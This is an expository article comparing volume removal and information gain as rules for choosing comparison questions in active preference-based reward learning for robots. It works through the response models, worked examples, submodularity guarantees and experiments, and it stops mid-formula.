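# Volume removal versus information gain in active reward learning for robots

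## Learning what a person wants from a robot by comparing trajectories

Active preference-based reward learning is a family of methods for learning how a person wants a robot to behave. The robot shows the person two ways of doing a task, the person says which is better, and the robot updates its estimate of what the person cares about before showing the next pair. This estimate is a reward function, which gives every possible behavior a number, higher for behavior the person likes more. The robot can use it to plan movements that it never showed to anyone. The methods are called "active" because an algorithm chooses pairs for which the person's answer should be informative, instead of drawing pairs at random.

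Researchers disagree about how the algorithm should choose which trajectories to compare. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) introduced a rule called volume removal. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proposed replacing it with information gain. Dorsa Sadigh co-wrote both papers, and the two methods differ in little besides this rule.

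### Why comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain examples of a person doing a task, assuming that the examples are close to the best possible. Bıyık (2022) writes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that they rarely are, because remote control is awkward, robots have many joints and people have cognitive limits. Sadigh and colleagues give the motion of a many-jointed arm and an aggressive driving maneuver as cases where a good example is hard to produce.

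In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) had 15 people use a keyboard to steer the seven-jointed arm of a Fetch robot toward a goal and past an obstacle. One version of the system learned from five demonstrations, the other from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants judged the version that used comparisons better at the task. The version that learned only from demonstrations often made no attempt to reach for the goal, because its learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. Since the better version also started from a demonstration, the study supports adding comparisons to demonstrations but doesn't show how well comparisons work alone.

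Even a skilled demonstration can mislead a robot about what a person wants, because people may dislike riding in a car that faithfully copies their own driving. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive a simulated 9.6-mile course. In a later session, the students rode as passengers through some of the same situations in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and, without their knowing it, their own. They tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own (p = .0121). On each task, 80 to 93 percent chose the style they believed was closest to their own, but 46 to 67 percent were wrong about which one that was. The sample was small, the simulator gave no sensation of motion, and the preference for a more defensive style was significant on only two of the four tasks.

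People also struggle to score behavior numerically. Most of us would find it hard to say whether a lane change deserves 61 points or 74, and Sadigh and colleagues give this difficulty as one reason for using comparisons. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), who describe a software library for these methods in *APReL*, add that ratings take more mental effort than comparisons. They also say that pushing a robot's arm into place can be unsafe, and that spoken instructions leave out the detail of how to do the task.

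### From an answer to the weights

A trajectory, written ξ, is the sequence of states and actions that a robot or car goes through in one run. Researchers summarize it in a short list of numbers, the trajectory features φ(ξ). For a car these might be average speed and distance to the nearest other vehicle. They then assume that the person's reward is a weighted sum of the features:

R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ)

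The reward weights w say how much the person cares about each feature, and in which direction. The designer supplies the features, so the robot has only w to learn. (If the designer leaves out something that the person cares about, no choice of w can express it.)

Doubling every weight doubles the reward of both trajectories and leaves the winner unchanged. Only the direction of w decides which trajectory wins, so Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, confine w to the unit ball, ‖w‖ ≤ 1. The other quantity to define is the feature difference of a pair:

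ψ = φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)

A person with weights w prefers ξ₁ exactly when w·ψ is positive. Asking about two pairs of trajectories with the same ψ therefore gives the same information about w, even if the pairs look completely different on screen.

Suppose people never make mistakes. The weights for which w·ψ = 0 form a plane through the origin, perpendicular to ψ. From each answer, the robot learns which side of that plane the true weights are on and can discard the other side. If all weights in the ball start out equally likely, the first answer removes exactly half of them whatever the question, because every plane through the center halves the ball. From the second question on, the choice matters, because a plane may split the remaining region evenly, cut off a thin slice, or miss it entirely.

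People do make mistakes, above all when the options are close. The usual response model, the softmax or logistic rule, makes the answer a matter of probability. Write I = +1 if the person picks ξ₁ and I = −1 if the person picks ξ₂. Then

P(I | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−I w·ψ))

When w·ψ is 0 the person picks each trajectory half the time, and when it is 2 they pick ξ₁ about 88 percent of the time. This makes the cut soft instead of hard. Weights far on the wrong side of the plane lose nearly all their probability, and weights near the plane lose about half. The softness depends on the length of ψ. If w is inside the unit ball, |w·ψ| can never exceed ‖ψ‖, so when ‖ψ‖ = 0.1 everyone picks ξ₁ between 47.5 and 52.5 percent of the time, whatever they want. A shorter w in the same direction describes a person with the same tastes but more erratic answers.

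To learn, the robot applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each w by the chance that a person with those weights would have given the answer:

p(w | I) ∝ P(I | w) p(w)

The resulting posterior becomes the prior for the next question. This update assumes that each answer depends only on the current question and w, so it ignores fatigue and changes of mind.

### One update by hand

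For example, a car's trajectories could be described by two features, average speed and the gap to the nearest vehicle, each on a scale from 0 to 3. There are only four candidate weight vectors, each with probability ¼ at the start. The first trajectory is fast and close to the other car, with φ(ξ₁) = (3, 1). The second is slower and leaves more room, with φ(ξ₂) = (1, 2). The difference is ψ = φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂) = (2, −1). The person picks the second trajectory.

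| Candidate w (speed, gap) | What this person likes | w·ψ | Chance of picking ξ₂ | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | speed only | 2.0 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | speed and room | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| (0, 1) | room only | −1.0 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | going slowly, with room | −2.0 | 0.88 | 0.41 |

Each posterior value is ¼ times the chance in the column before it, divided by the sum of the four products, which is 0.53. The softmax leaves all four candidates with some probability, including a fair amount for the second, which favors ξ₁ only mildly. A noiseless model would have ruled out the first two and given the others ½ each.

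The robot next asks the person to compare two trajectories that keep the same gap and differ only in speed, ψ = (2, 0), and the person picks the slower one. The posterior probabilities of the four candidates become 0.01, 0.08, 0.32 and 0.59. The third candidate puts no weight on speed, so it gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and its posterior probability changes only because the others' do.

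### Why the robot holds samples

Real weights vary continuously, and after a dozen answers the posterior is a product of a dozen softmax curves over the ball, with no simple formula for its integral. A grid quickly becomes too large as the number of features grows, since ten values per weight means 10,000 points for four features and ten billion for ten.

Researchers therefore represent the posterior by a set of samples, which they draw with a Metropolis method. The algorithm starts at some w and proposes a small random step to a new one. It accepts the step if the new point has higher posterior probability, and otherwise accepts it with probability equal to the ratio of the new point's posterior probability to the old one's. After the first answer above, it would accept a step from (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.8) with probability 0.40/0.73, or about 55 percent. The unknown total cancels in the ratio,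 so the algorithm never has to compute it. Steps out of the ball have probability zero. After enough steps, the algorithm has visited each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so averages over the visited points can approximate integrals.

Biyik, Anari and Sadigh use 1,000 samples and an adaptive version of the method. To speed up sampling, they replace the softmax with a simpler function, min(1, exp(I w·ψ)), which assigns a likelihood of 1 to weights that agree with the answer and an exponentially smaller likelihood to the rest. Like the softmax, this function is log-concave, so the posterior has a single peak instead of several where the walk could get stuck.

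### Why the choice of question matters

Comparisons are easy to answer, but each answer gives little information. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. In their paper on the APReL library, Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a person choosing between a car that speeds up at an intersection and one that slows down. A demonstration, by contrast, reveals an action at every time step. Errors in the person's answers reduce the information further. In the worked example, the uncertainty over four equally likely candidates fell from 2 bits to 1.74 after the first answer, whereas an error-free answer would have removed a full bit.

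Random questions waste much of this small allowance. Suppose there are two features and the answers so far have narrowed the direction of w to an arc of 10 degrees. A random line through the origin crosses that arc with probability 1/18. Otherwise, ignoring noise, the robot could have predicted the answer.

Ideally the robot would plan all its questions together. But the best choice for each question depends on the earlier answers, so with two possible answers per question, a plan for 15 questions is a tree with 32,767 points where the robot must choose a question. Robotics papers cite Ailon's work on ranking items from pairwise preferences as evidence of the general difficulty. According to *Active Learning Using Smooth Relative Regret Approximations with Applications* (2011), finding the ranking that best fits the answers is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time),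 even for a learner that already has every answer. The robot's problem is related but different, and the size of the tree is enough to show that planning every question in advance is impractical.

Both volume removal and information gain therefore choose questions greedily. The robot scores each possible question by how its answer is expected to change the current posterior, asks the one with the best score, updates the posterior, and repeats, without planning for later questions. The two methods differ in the score they use, which is called the selection objective.

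### How researchers test the methods

The same four tasks recur in the literature. The linear system is abstract, with three controls and six state values that serve directly as features. Driver is a two-dimensional highway simulation whose features are position in the lane, speed, heading and distance to other vehicles. In Tosser, a simulated robot throws a capsule-shaped object toward baskets, and the features describe how far and how high the object flies, how often it flips and how close it lands to a basket. In Fetch, the arm from the keyboard study, either simulated or physical, has to reach a goal while staying low and clear of an obstacle.

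In simulation the researcher draws a true weight vector w* at random, generates answers from the response model and watches the robot's estimate close in. The standard score is the alignment metric, the cosine between true and learned weights. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık and colleagues average it over the M posterior samples w₁, …, w_M:

m = (1/M) Σᵢ (w*·wᵢ) / (‖w*‖ ‖wᵢ‖)

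A value of 1 means a perfect match in direction, and 0 means the estimate is no better than a random guess. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh instead take one cosine, between w* and the mean of the posterior. If the true weights in the example are (−0.6, 0.8), the averaged version rises from 0.37 to 0.71 with the first answer, while the cosine with the posterior mean is already 0.85. Averaging lowers the value when the posterior is spread out, and taking the mean first hides some of that spread. Numbers from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

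*Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) showed by worst-case analysis and examples that common measures of reward learning can fail to indicate how good the learned behavior is. The cosine score also depends on the true w*, which is unknown for a real person. A newer measure, the trajectory alignment coefficient in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), uses a person's preferences instead of a true reward.

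Researchers have compared the two rules since 2019, on these tasks and mostly by this score. Volume removal picks the question whose answer is expected to remove the most probability from the candidate weights, and information gain picks the one whose answer is expected to give the most information about them. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal leads robots to ask people to choose between trajectories they can hardly tell apart, and that this hurts learning. Researchers disagree about how far this is true and under what conditions.

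## Volume removal: choosing the question that cuts away the most candidate rewards

Sadigh and colleagues designed volume removal for systems with too many possible behaviors to list. In her doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), Sadigh presents the method, a proof about it and the simulations used to test it.

### Questions built from continuous trajectories

Earlier programs that learned from comparisons typically picked their questions from a fixed or sampled set. Driving has no natural set of questions, because each one consists of a starting state, the movements of another car, and two different sequences of controls for the person's own car, all of which vary continuously. The weights that the answers should reveal also vary continuously. Sadigh argues that a sampled set covers such a space too thinly, so the robot should build each question by optimization.

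The optimizer can only pair trajectories that obey the dynamics, so a car can't jump sideways into the next lane. Both trajectories must also share one scenario, meaning the same starting state and the same movements of the other car. Otherwise a person might prefer a trajectory only because the other driver behaved better in it. These conditions define a feasible set F of feature differences ψ, which the robot searches. In Sadigh's method, building scenarios also lets the robot ask about situations that rarely turn up in recorded driving, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

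### What "volume" means

The robot's distribution over the weights w integrates to 1. Each update multiplies the density at every w by a probability below 1, so the integral falls below 1 until Bayes' rule normalizes it. Volume is the value of this integral before normalization, and an answer removes volume equal to the drop in the integral.

Volume removal would literally remove volume if people made no mistakes. With a uniform starting distribution, the mass lost after an answer would then equal the fraction of the ball that the answer cuts off. But under the softmax model, every w loses some of its mass, even those consistent with the answer.

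In the worked example with four candidates, the products added up to 0.53 before the division, so the person's answer removed a volume of 0.47. That 0.53 is also the probability the robot assigned to this answer before asking. An answer with a probability of 90 percent removes only a tenth of the volume, while a surprising answer removes most of it.

### The max-min objective

The robot has to choose its question before it knows the answer. Sadigh and colleagues have it plan for the less helpful one:

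max over ψ in F of min{ E[1 − P(I = +1 | w)], E[1 − P(I = −1 | w)] }

Both expectations are over the current distribution of w. The first is the volume the robot removes if the person picks ξ₁, and the second is the volume it removes if the person picks ξ₂. The smaller one is the least volume the robot will remove, whichever trajectory the person picks. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, describe this inner minimum as robustness against the person's preference.

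After the first answer in the worked example, the four candidates had probabilities of 0.06, 0.19, 0.34 and 0.41. The robot could now ask about two trajectories that differ only in speed, or two that differ only in the gap to the other car. The table gives the volume each answer would remove, as a share of the volume left after the first answer.

| Question | ψ (speed, gap) | Chance of picking ξ₁ | Removed if ξ₁ | Removed if ξ₂ | Score |
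|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster or slower, same gap | (2, 0) | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| More or less room, same speed | (0, 2) | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The robot asks about speed because it can already guess the answer to the question about the gap. Three of the four candidate rewards favor more room, and the fourth has little probability left. The gap question would remove a lot of volume if the person gave the unexpected answer, but the minimum counts only the answer that removes the least.

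With real weights, the robot replaces each expectation with an average over its M samples, so E[1 − P(I | w)] becomes (1/M) Σᵢ (1 − P(I | wᵢ)). This average is a smooth function of ψ, which depends on the starting state and the controls, so a gradient-based optimizer can adjust the two trajectories until the score stops improving.

### The expected-value form

Later papers usually average over the answers instead of assuming the worse one. This version also covers questions with K options instead of two. In the notation of Bıyık and colleagues, a question Q is a set of K trajectories, and q is the one that the person picks:

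max over Q of E_q E_w[1 − P(q | Q, w)]

The outer expectation weights each answer by the probability that the robot currently gives it. Writing p_q for that probability, the objective is Σ_q p_q(1 − p_q), which equals 1 − Σ_q p_q². The robot estimates each p_q by averaging P(q | Q, wᵢ) over its samples, so maximizing the objective amounts to this:

min over Q of Σ_q ( Σᵢ P(q | Q, wᵢ) )²

The sum of squares is smallest when all K answers are equally likely, and the objective then reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/K.

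With two options, the expected volume removed is 2p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the person picks ξ₁. The max-min score is the volume removed by the answer that removes least, which is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Both rise as p approaches ½ from either side, so they rank any set of pairwise questions in the same order. With three or more options, they can rank questions differently. Predicted probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a max-min score of 0.5 and an expected volume removed of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.2 give a lower max-min score, 0.45, but a higher expected volume removed, about 0.6.

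In both versions, the weights enter only through the predicted probability of each answer. If people never made mistakes, the robot would need only these probabilities to choose its questions. A question with p = ½ would split the remaining candidates in half, and its answer would provide one bit of information. Volume removal would then amount to a binary search over the ball.

If people can make mistakes, a predicted probability of ½ can arise in different ways. Half of the candidate rewards may predict that the person will certainly pick ξ₁ and the other half that they will certainly pick ξ₂, or every candidate may give each trajectory a probability of ½. Volume removal gives both questions the top score. This leads to the main objection from Bıyık and colleagues, that a question showing the same trajectory twice is optimal under volume removal.

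### Diminishing returns and the greedy guarantee

A robot that picks one question at a time might, in principle, do much worse than one that plans its whole series of questions. Sadigh and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse, measured in volume. The proof depends on submodularity, a mathematical form of diminishing returns. A function f on sets of items is submodular if adding an item e to a small set A raises f by at least as much as adding it to any larger set B that contains A:

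f(A ∪ {e}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {e}) − f(B)

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, illustrate this with sensors that each cover a patch of ground. A new sensor adds less when existing sensors already cover part of its patch. Nemhauser and colleagues showed in 1978 that if such a function also never decreases as the set grows, a greedy algorithm that always adds the most useful item finds a set close to the best possible.

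Unlike with these sensors, the robot hears the answer to each question before it chooses the next. Golovin and Krause extended the idea to cases like this, such as placing sensors that may turn out to be broken, where the planner learns whether each one works before placing the next. They proved that greedy selection is close to the best adaptive strategy if the objective is adaptive submodular, meaning that the expected gain from an item, given everything observed so far, never goes up as the planner observes more. They also proved that, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, some problems without this property have no efficient algorithm that gets anywhere near the best strategy.

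Removed volume is adaptive submodular, which can be shown directly for pairwise questions. Let a be the mass that would remain if the person picked ξ₁, and b the mass that would remain if they picked ξ₂. The current mass is a + b, and the expected volume removed is 2ab/(a + b), which increases with both a and b. Answering any other question first multiplies the density everywhere by a factor below 1, which lowers a and b and therefore the expected volume removed by the original question.

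The argument works only because volume leaves out the division in Bayes' rule. In the worked example, the question about speed would remove 0.48 of the volume on average if the robot asked it first, but only 0.26 after the first answer. As a share of the remaining mass, its expected gain rises slightly, from 0.48 to 0.50, because the robot is now less sure of the answer. The gain would therefore not be adaptive submodular if it were measured as a share. The robot would choose the same question either way, since the remaining mass is the same for every question it could ask next.

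Sadigh uses results from Golovin and Krause to show that l greedy questions remove, in expectation, at least 1 − e^(−l/k) times the volume that the best adaptive strategy removes with k questions. Setting l = k ln(1/ε) gives the usual form of the theorem, in which a greedy robot that asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best strategy removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume. For ε = 0.05, ln(1/ε) is about 3, so 30 greedy questions remove at least 95 percent as much volume as the best strategy does with 10. If both ask the same number of questions, the guarantee is 63 percent.

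The theory of greedy selection requires maximizing the average volume removed over the possible answers, whereas the algorithm maximizes the minimum. Sadigh shows in the proof that the two are equivalent for pairwise questions, so the theory still applies.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem assumes that people answer according to the softmax model, that the samples represent the distribution exactly, and that the optimizer always finds the best question. Sadigh doesn't expect the last two to hold in practice, and writes that for the algorithm as it runs "one cannot generally make any strict claims" about convergence. The optimizer may stop at a question that is better than similar questions but not the best overall. The program also updates with the truncated likelihood, which makes sampling faster, instead of the softmax that the theorem assumes. When Bıyık and Sadigh ran the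 method on further simulated tasks in 2018, it learned poorly on Tosser and on Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. They suspected that the optimizer was the cause.

Even if all the assumptions held, the guarantee would apply only to volume. Bıyık and colleagues accept the theorem but point out that it guarantees little about how well the robot learns w, because it concerns the unnormalized distribution. For example, everyone answers pairs with ‖ψ‖ = 0.1 almost at random, yet each answer removes about half of the volume, and ten answers remove more than 99.8 percent of it. Each answer can favor one weight vector over another by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. Ten answers can favor it by a factor of at most about 2.7, so the robot still knows very little about the person.

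The guarantee is also easy to satisfy. Five answers to evenly balanced questions remove 31/32 of the volume, or 97 percent, and no strategy can remove more than 100 percent. After the first few questions, a guarantee of 95 percent of the best possible removal therefore hardly separates a good strategy from a mediocre one, and Sadigh's simulations ran for 200 questions. The theorem shows that choosing questions one at a time is nearly as good as the best strategy by the method's own measure, but the proof has no bearing on whether that measure is a good one.

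### The driving simulations of 2017

Sadigh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car sharing the road with one other vehicle. Each trajectory lasted five time steps. Five features measured closeness to the road's edges, staying in the lane, speed relative to the limit, alignment with the road, and closeness to the other car. A simulated user with known true weights answered the questions by comparing the rewards of the two trajectories. The researchers scored the estimate with the alignment metric, averaged over the distribution.

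Sadigh and colleagues compared volume removal with two alternatives. The non-active version drew two weight vectors at random from the distribution updated with the user's earlier answers, computed the best trajectory for each, and asked the user to choose between them. It didn't look for the question that would teach the most, but they preferred it to showing random trajectories, which would have been too easy to beat. The non-synthesis version searched a sampled set of questions instead of building new ones by continuous optimization.

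Volume removal with synthesized questions came closer to the true weights than the non-active version (t(1999) = 122.379, p < .0001) and the non-synthesis version (t(1999) = 35.39, p < .0001). After 200 questions, the distribution over the weights had converged close to the true values of all five.

These test statistics make the result look more certain than it is. They imply 2,000 paired measurements, which matches ten runs of 200 questions each. If the measurements came from those runs, most are successive steps of the same run and far from independent. A small but consistent difference can also produce a large t value. The direction of the result is still clear, and choosing questions actively affected the statistics much more than synthesizing them did.

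In a further test, all the algorithms did better when they could choose feature differences directly, without having to find trajectories that produce them. Active selection still helped, but synthesis no longer had any advantage over searching a discrete set. Sadigh explains that the five-dimensional space of feature differences is small enough for a sampled set to cover well, and that a discrete search can't get stuck in a local optimum. On this account, synthesis helps because good trajectories are hard to find in a large, constrained space, not because of anything specific to volume removal.

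No version in these experiments used a different selection objective, so the simulations can't show that volume is a better score than any other. They do support choosing questions actively, and synthesizing them when trajectories are hard to find.

### Where researchers took it next

Volume removal spread quickly. Bıyık and colleagues called it a popular approach in the 2019 paper that proposed replacing it, and in 2022 Bıyık still described it as the dominant one.

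His dissertation combines volume removal with demonstrations. The robot first learns a rough distribution over w from one or more demonstrations, then uses volume removal to choose comparisons that refine it. In simulations with eight repetitions per task, one demonstration and 10 comparisons gave an alignment that comparisons alone took 30 questions to reach on Driver, 35 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Fetch reaching task. On the reaching task, where good demonstrations are hard to give, the robot learned more slowly when it started from three demonstrations than from one.

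Bıyık also describes an extension to rewards that change over time. A driver may be cooperative at one moment and competitive at the next, depending on what has just happened on the road. One weight vector can't describe both, so the robot learns a set of weights for each mode and a second set of parameters for how the last trajectory affects the chance of switching modes. To learn about switching, it has to ask questions in sequence. It shows the person one trajectory without asking for a choice, then asks for two comparisons in a row and updates on both answers together. The robot again chooses these sequences by volume removal.

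Volume removal often presents pairs of very similar trajectories, as Bıyık and colleagues explain in their paper on APReL. Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer, who worked on learning models of aircraft encounters from experts' preferences, therefore combined several objectives, using a measure of how much candidate rewards disagree about a pair. Two of the researchers who had extended volume removal to batches in 2018 eventually gave it up as well. In their 2024 work on the same problem, Bıyık and colleagues choose questions by information gain.

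## Information gain: choosing the question whose answer says the most about the reward

In 2019, Bıyık, Palan, Landolfi, Losey and Sadigh kept the weighted features, the softmax response model and the greedy choice of questions. They changed only the score, from volume removal to mutual information, a standard quantity in information theory. They give the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for plates, knowing only that the right speed is between 0 and 10 meters per second. It could split the possibilities in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, but hardly anyone can tell those apart, so the answer would be close to random. Bıyık and colleagues argue that the robot should weigh how much it would learn from a correct answer against how confidently the person can give one. Mutual information makes this trade-off without a separate term for how easy the question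 is.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy in bits is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has 0.47, and a coin with two heads has 0. The four equally likely candidates in the worked example have an entropy of 2 bits, since two yes-or-no questions with reliable answers could identify the right one. For weights that vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. The result can be negative, but differences in entropy still measure changes in uncertainty. For example, halving a uniformly filled region lowers its entropy by exactly one bit.

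The mutual information between the weights and the answer q to a question Q is the expected drop in entropy over w:

I(w; q | Q) = H(w) − E_q[H(w | Q, q)]

H(w) is the entropy of the robot's current distribution over w, and the other term is the expected entropy after the answer. Bıyık and colleagues call the difference information gain. A surprising answer can increase the entropy, but answers never increase it on average, so information gain is never negative.

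The idea of choosing questions by information gain is older than its use in robotics. According to *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021), the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in the 1950s that experimenters always perform the experiment with the greatest expected gain in information and stop once they have gained a preset amount. David MacKay used information measures in 1992 to choose training data in machine learning. Houlsby and colleagues applied the approach to both classification and preferences in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), calling it Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). In their classification tests, BALD needed less data on average than the other methods to reach the same accuracy. Bıyık and colleagues, who cite some of this work, applied information gain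 to learning robot rewards and interpreted it in terms of the person answering.

### The robot's uncertainty and the human's uncertainty

The definition is awkward to use directly, because the robot would have to work out a new posterior, and its entropy, for every possible answer to every question it considers. A short derivation gives an easier form. Each entropy is the average of a negative logarithm, so the drop in entropy is

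I = E[log₂ p(w | Q, q) − log₂ p(w)]

The average runs over pairs of w and q: weights from the robot's current distribution, and an answer that a person with those weights might give. Bayes' rule states that p(w | Q, q) = P(q | Q, w) p(w) / P(q | Q). Substituting this makes p(w) cancel:

I = E[log₂ P(q | Q, w) − log₂ P(q | Q)]

Now only probabilities of answers remain. The average of −log₂ P(q | Q) is the entropy of the answer as the robot sees it. The average of −log₂ P(q | Q, w) is the entropy the answer would still have if the robot knew w. So

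I = H(q | Q) − E_w[H(q | Q, w)]

Bıyık and colleagues call H(q | Q) the robot's uncertainty and E_w[H(q | Q, w)] the human's uncertainty. A good question is one that the robot can't predict the answer to, but that a person with any particular weights could answer confidently.

The first question in the worked example had ψ = (2, −1). The table shows how unpredictable each candidate's answer would be.

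| Candidate w (speed, gap) | Chance of picking ξ₁ | Entropy of this person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| (0, 1) | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Averaged over the four candidates, the probability that the human picks ξ₁ is 0.47, so the robot's uncertainty about the answer is almost exactly 1 bit. The human's uncertainty is the average of the last column, 0.72 bits, and subtracting it gives an information gain of 0.28 bits. The original definition gives the same number. The entropy over the candidates starts at 2 bits and falls to 1.69 if the human picks ξ₁ or 1.74 if they pick ξ₂. The average is 1.72, which is a drop of 0.28 bits.

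If people never made mistakes, the human's uncertainty would be zero and only the robot's would count. The best question comparing two trajectories would then be the one whose answers are closest to equally likely, as under volume removal. When people do make mistakes, the two rules can rank evenly balanced questions differently, because only information gain subtracts the unpredictability that comes from the person. For example, a question that shows the same trajectory twice is evenly balanced, but its information gain is zero, the lowest possible.

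The "human's uncertainty" is the response model's prediction, however, not a measurement of how hard the person finds the question. Two videos can be hard to compare for reasons that the features don't capture. The robot also averages over all its candidate weights, so a question that would be easy under most of them may still be hard for the actual person. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by the accuracy of its model of the person. They suggest that a designer who wants easier questions could weight the human's uncertainty more heavily, but leave this to future work.

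### Computing the score from samples

With M samples w₁, …, w_M from the posterior, the robot replaces each average over w with an average over the samples. The information gain of a question with K trajectories becomes

(1/M) Σ_q Σᵢ P(q | Q, wᵢ) log₂( M · P(q | Q, wᵢ) / Σⱼ P(q | Q, wⱼ) )

The fraction is the probability of an answer under one sample divided by its average probability under all of them. If the answer probabilities are the same under every sample, every fraction equals 1, so the logarithms and the score are 0.

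Volume removal and information gain both start from the same K × M probabilities. Volume removal adds them up for each answer and squares the sums, while information gain also takes a logarithm for each probability. For both, the number of operations per question grows in proportion to K × M. In their 2019 simulations, Bıyık and colleagues used 100 samples and a pool of 500,000 pairs, so either rule needed about 50 million softmax evaluations to choose one question.

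Scores that measure the error of the estimate more directly can take much more computation. In *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019) point out that choosing the question that minimizes the expected squared error would require a fresh batch of samples for each possible answer to each candidate question. Information gain needs one batch per round, because it uses only the probabilities of answers under the current posterior.

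### The guarantee of 2019 and its withdrawal

In the 2019 paper, Bıyık and colleagues stated a theorem much like the one Sadigh and colleagues had proved for volume removal. If the robot chooses questions greedily from a finite pool and its samples are exact, it gains at least 1 − ε times as much information as it would from the best sequence, using ln(1/ε) times as many questions. The paper lists having the same theoretical guarantees as volume removal among the advantages of information gain.

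The proof relies on mutual information being submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns, which holds when the robot fixes the set of questions in advance. Given w, the answers are independent, so the information in a set S of answers is their joint entropy minus the sum of the human's uncertainty about each one. Joint entropy has diminishing returns, and subtracting the sum preserves them. Krause and Guestrin used this kind of argument in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) to show that greedy selection finds a set of observations with at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the information in the best set of the same size.

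But the robot hears each answer before it chooses the next question. As with volume removal, a guarantee for that situation requires adaptive submodularity, which means that no answer can raise the expected gain from a later question. In the journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık and colleagues write that information gain is submodular but not adaptive submodular, and so has no such guarantee. Bıyık repeats this in his dissertation. The reason, given in an appendix on a related objective, is that the diminishing returns hold only while the answers are unobserved.

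A small example shows how the gain can rise. Suppose there are only two candidates, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. On some question, A would pick ξ₁ and B would pick ξ₂, each 90 percent of the time. The information gain is 0.21 bits. If the person picks ξ₂, the two candidates become equally likely, and another question with the same ψ has a gain of 0.53 bits. If the person picks ξ₁, the gain of that next question falls to 0.03 bits. The average over the two answers is 0.12 bits, lower than 0.21, as submodularity requires. Adaptive submodularity would also rule out the rise to 0.53 after the answer ξ₂.

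The guarantee for volume removal holds only for the unnormalized volume. Information gain directly measures what the robot has learned, but the known guarantees that greedy selection comes close to the best adaptive strategy require further conditions, such as error-free answers or a limit on how noisy the answers are.

A weaker version of the 2019 theorem still holds. On average, k greedy questions gain at least 63 percent as much information as the best fixed list of k questions. At any stage, the robot has a shortfall, which is the information in that list minus the information gained so far, and asking the whole list would still gain at least this much on average. The gains of the k questions taken singly add up to at least the gain of the whole list, so one of them provides at least 1/k of the shortfall. The greedy robot picks a question that is at least as good, and applying this argument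 to each of its k questions gives the 63 percent bound.

The 63 percent guarantee is weak because it compares the greedy rule with fixed lists of questions, which can be poor. Suppose that w has two features, its direction lies somewhere on a known arc, and the person never makes mistakes. Seven fixed questions cut the arc into at most eight pieces, which gives at most 3 bits. A robot that hears each answer before choosing the next question can halve the remaining arc seven times, which gives 7 bits. The greedy rule does this, so it can do much better than the guarantee.

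In other cases, greedy selection falls short of the best strategy. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* explains that accepting a modest gain early on can make larger gains possible later, which a greedy rule never does. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) showed in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* that greedy binary search is near-optimal when observations are error-free but can perform very poorly when they are noisy. Chen, Hassani and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential Information Maximization*, studied when greedy information gain is near-optimal under noise. Their bound depends on a separability condition on the noise, and they give examples where the separability is too small and the greedy policy fails to select informative tests. Bıyık and colleagues don't check such a condition for robot questions.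 It could be hard to meet in pools where many pairs have small feature differences, since everyone answers those almost at random.

### Bounds from a related problem

Canal and colleagues study a different setting, in which a person chooses between items such as foods. Each item is a point in space, and the person prefers items close to an unknown ideal point w. The answers follow a logistic rule, and each comparison cuts the space with a plane, as it does for robots. Here the plane lies halfway between the two items and can be anywhere, whereas in robot reward learning it always passes through the origin.

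Their results concern the projected variance of a question, which in the notation for trajectories is σ² = ψᵀΣψ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the posterior. It is the variance of w·ψ, so it measures how much the candidate rewards disagree about the pair. For questions with a predicted probability of ½, they prove that the information gain is at least

(1 − c) · (1 − h(1 / (1 + exp(−cσ/2))))

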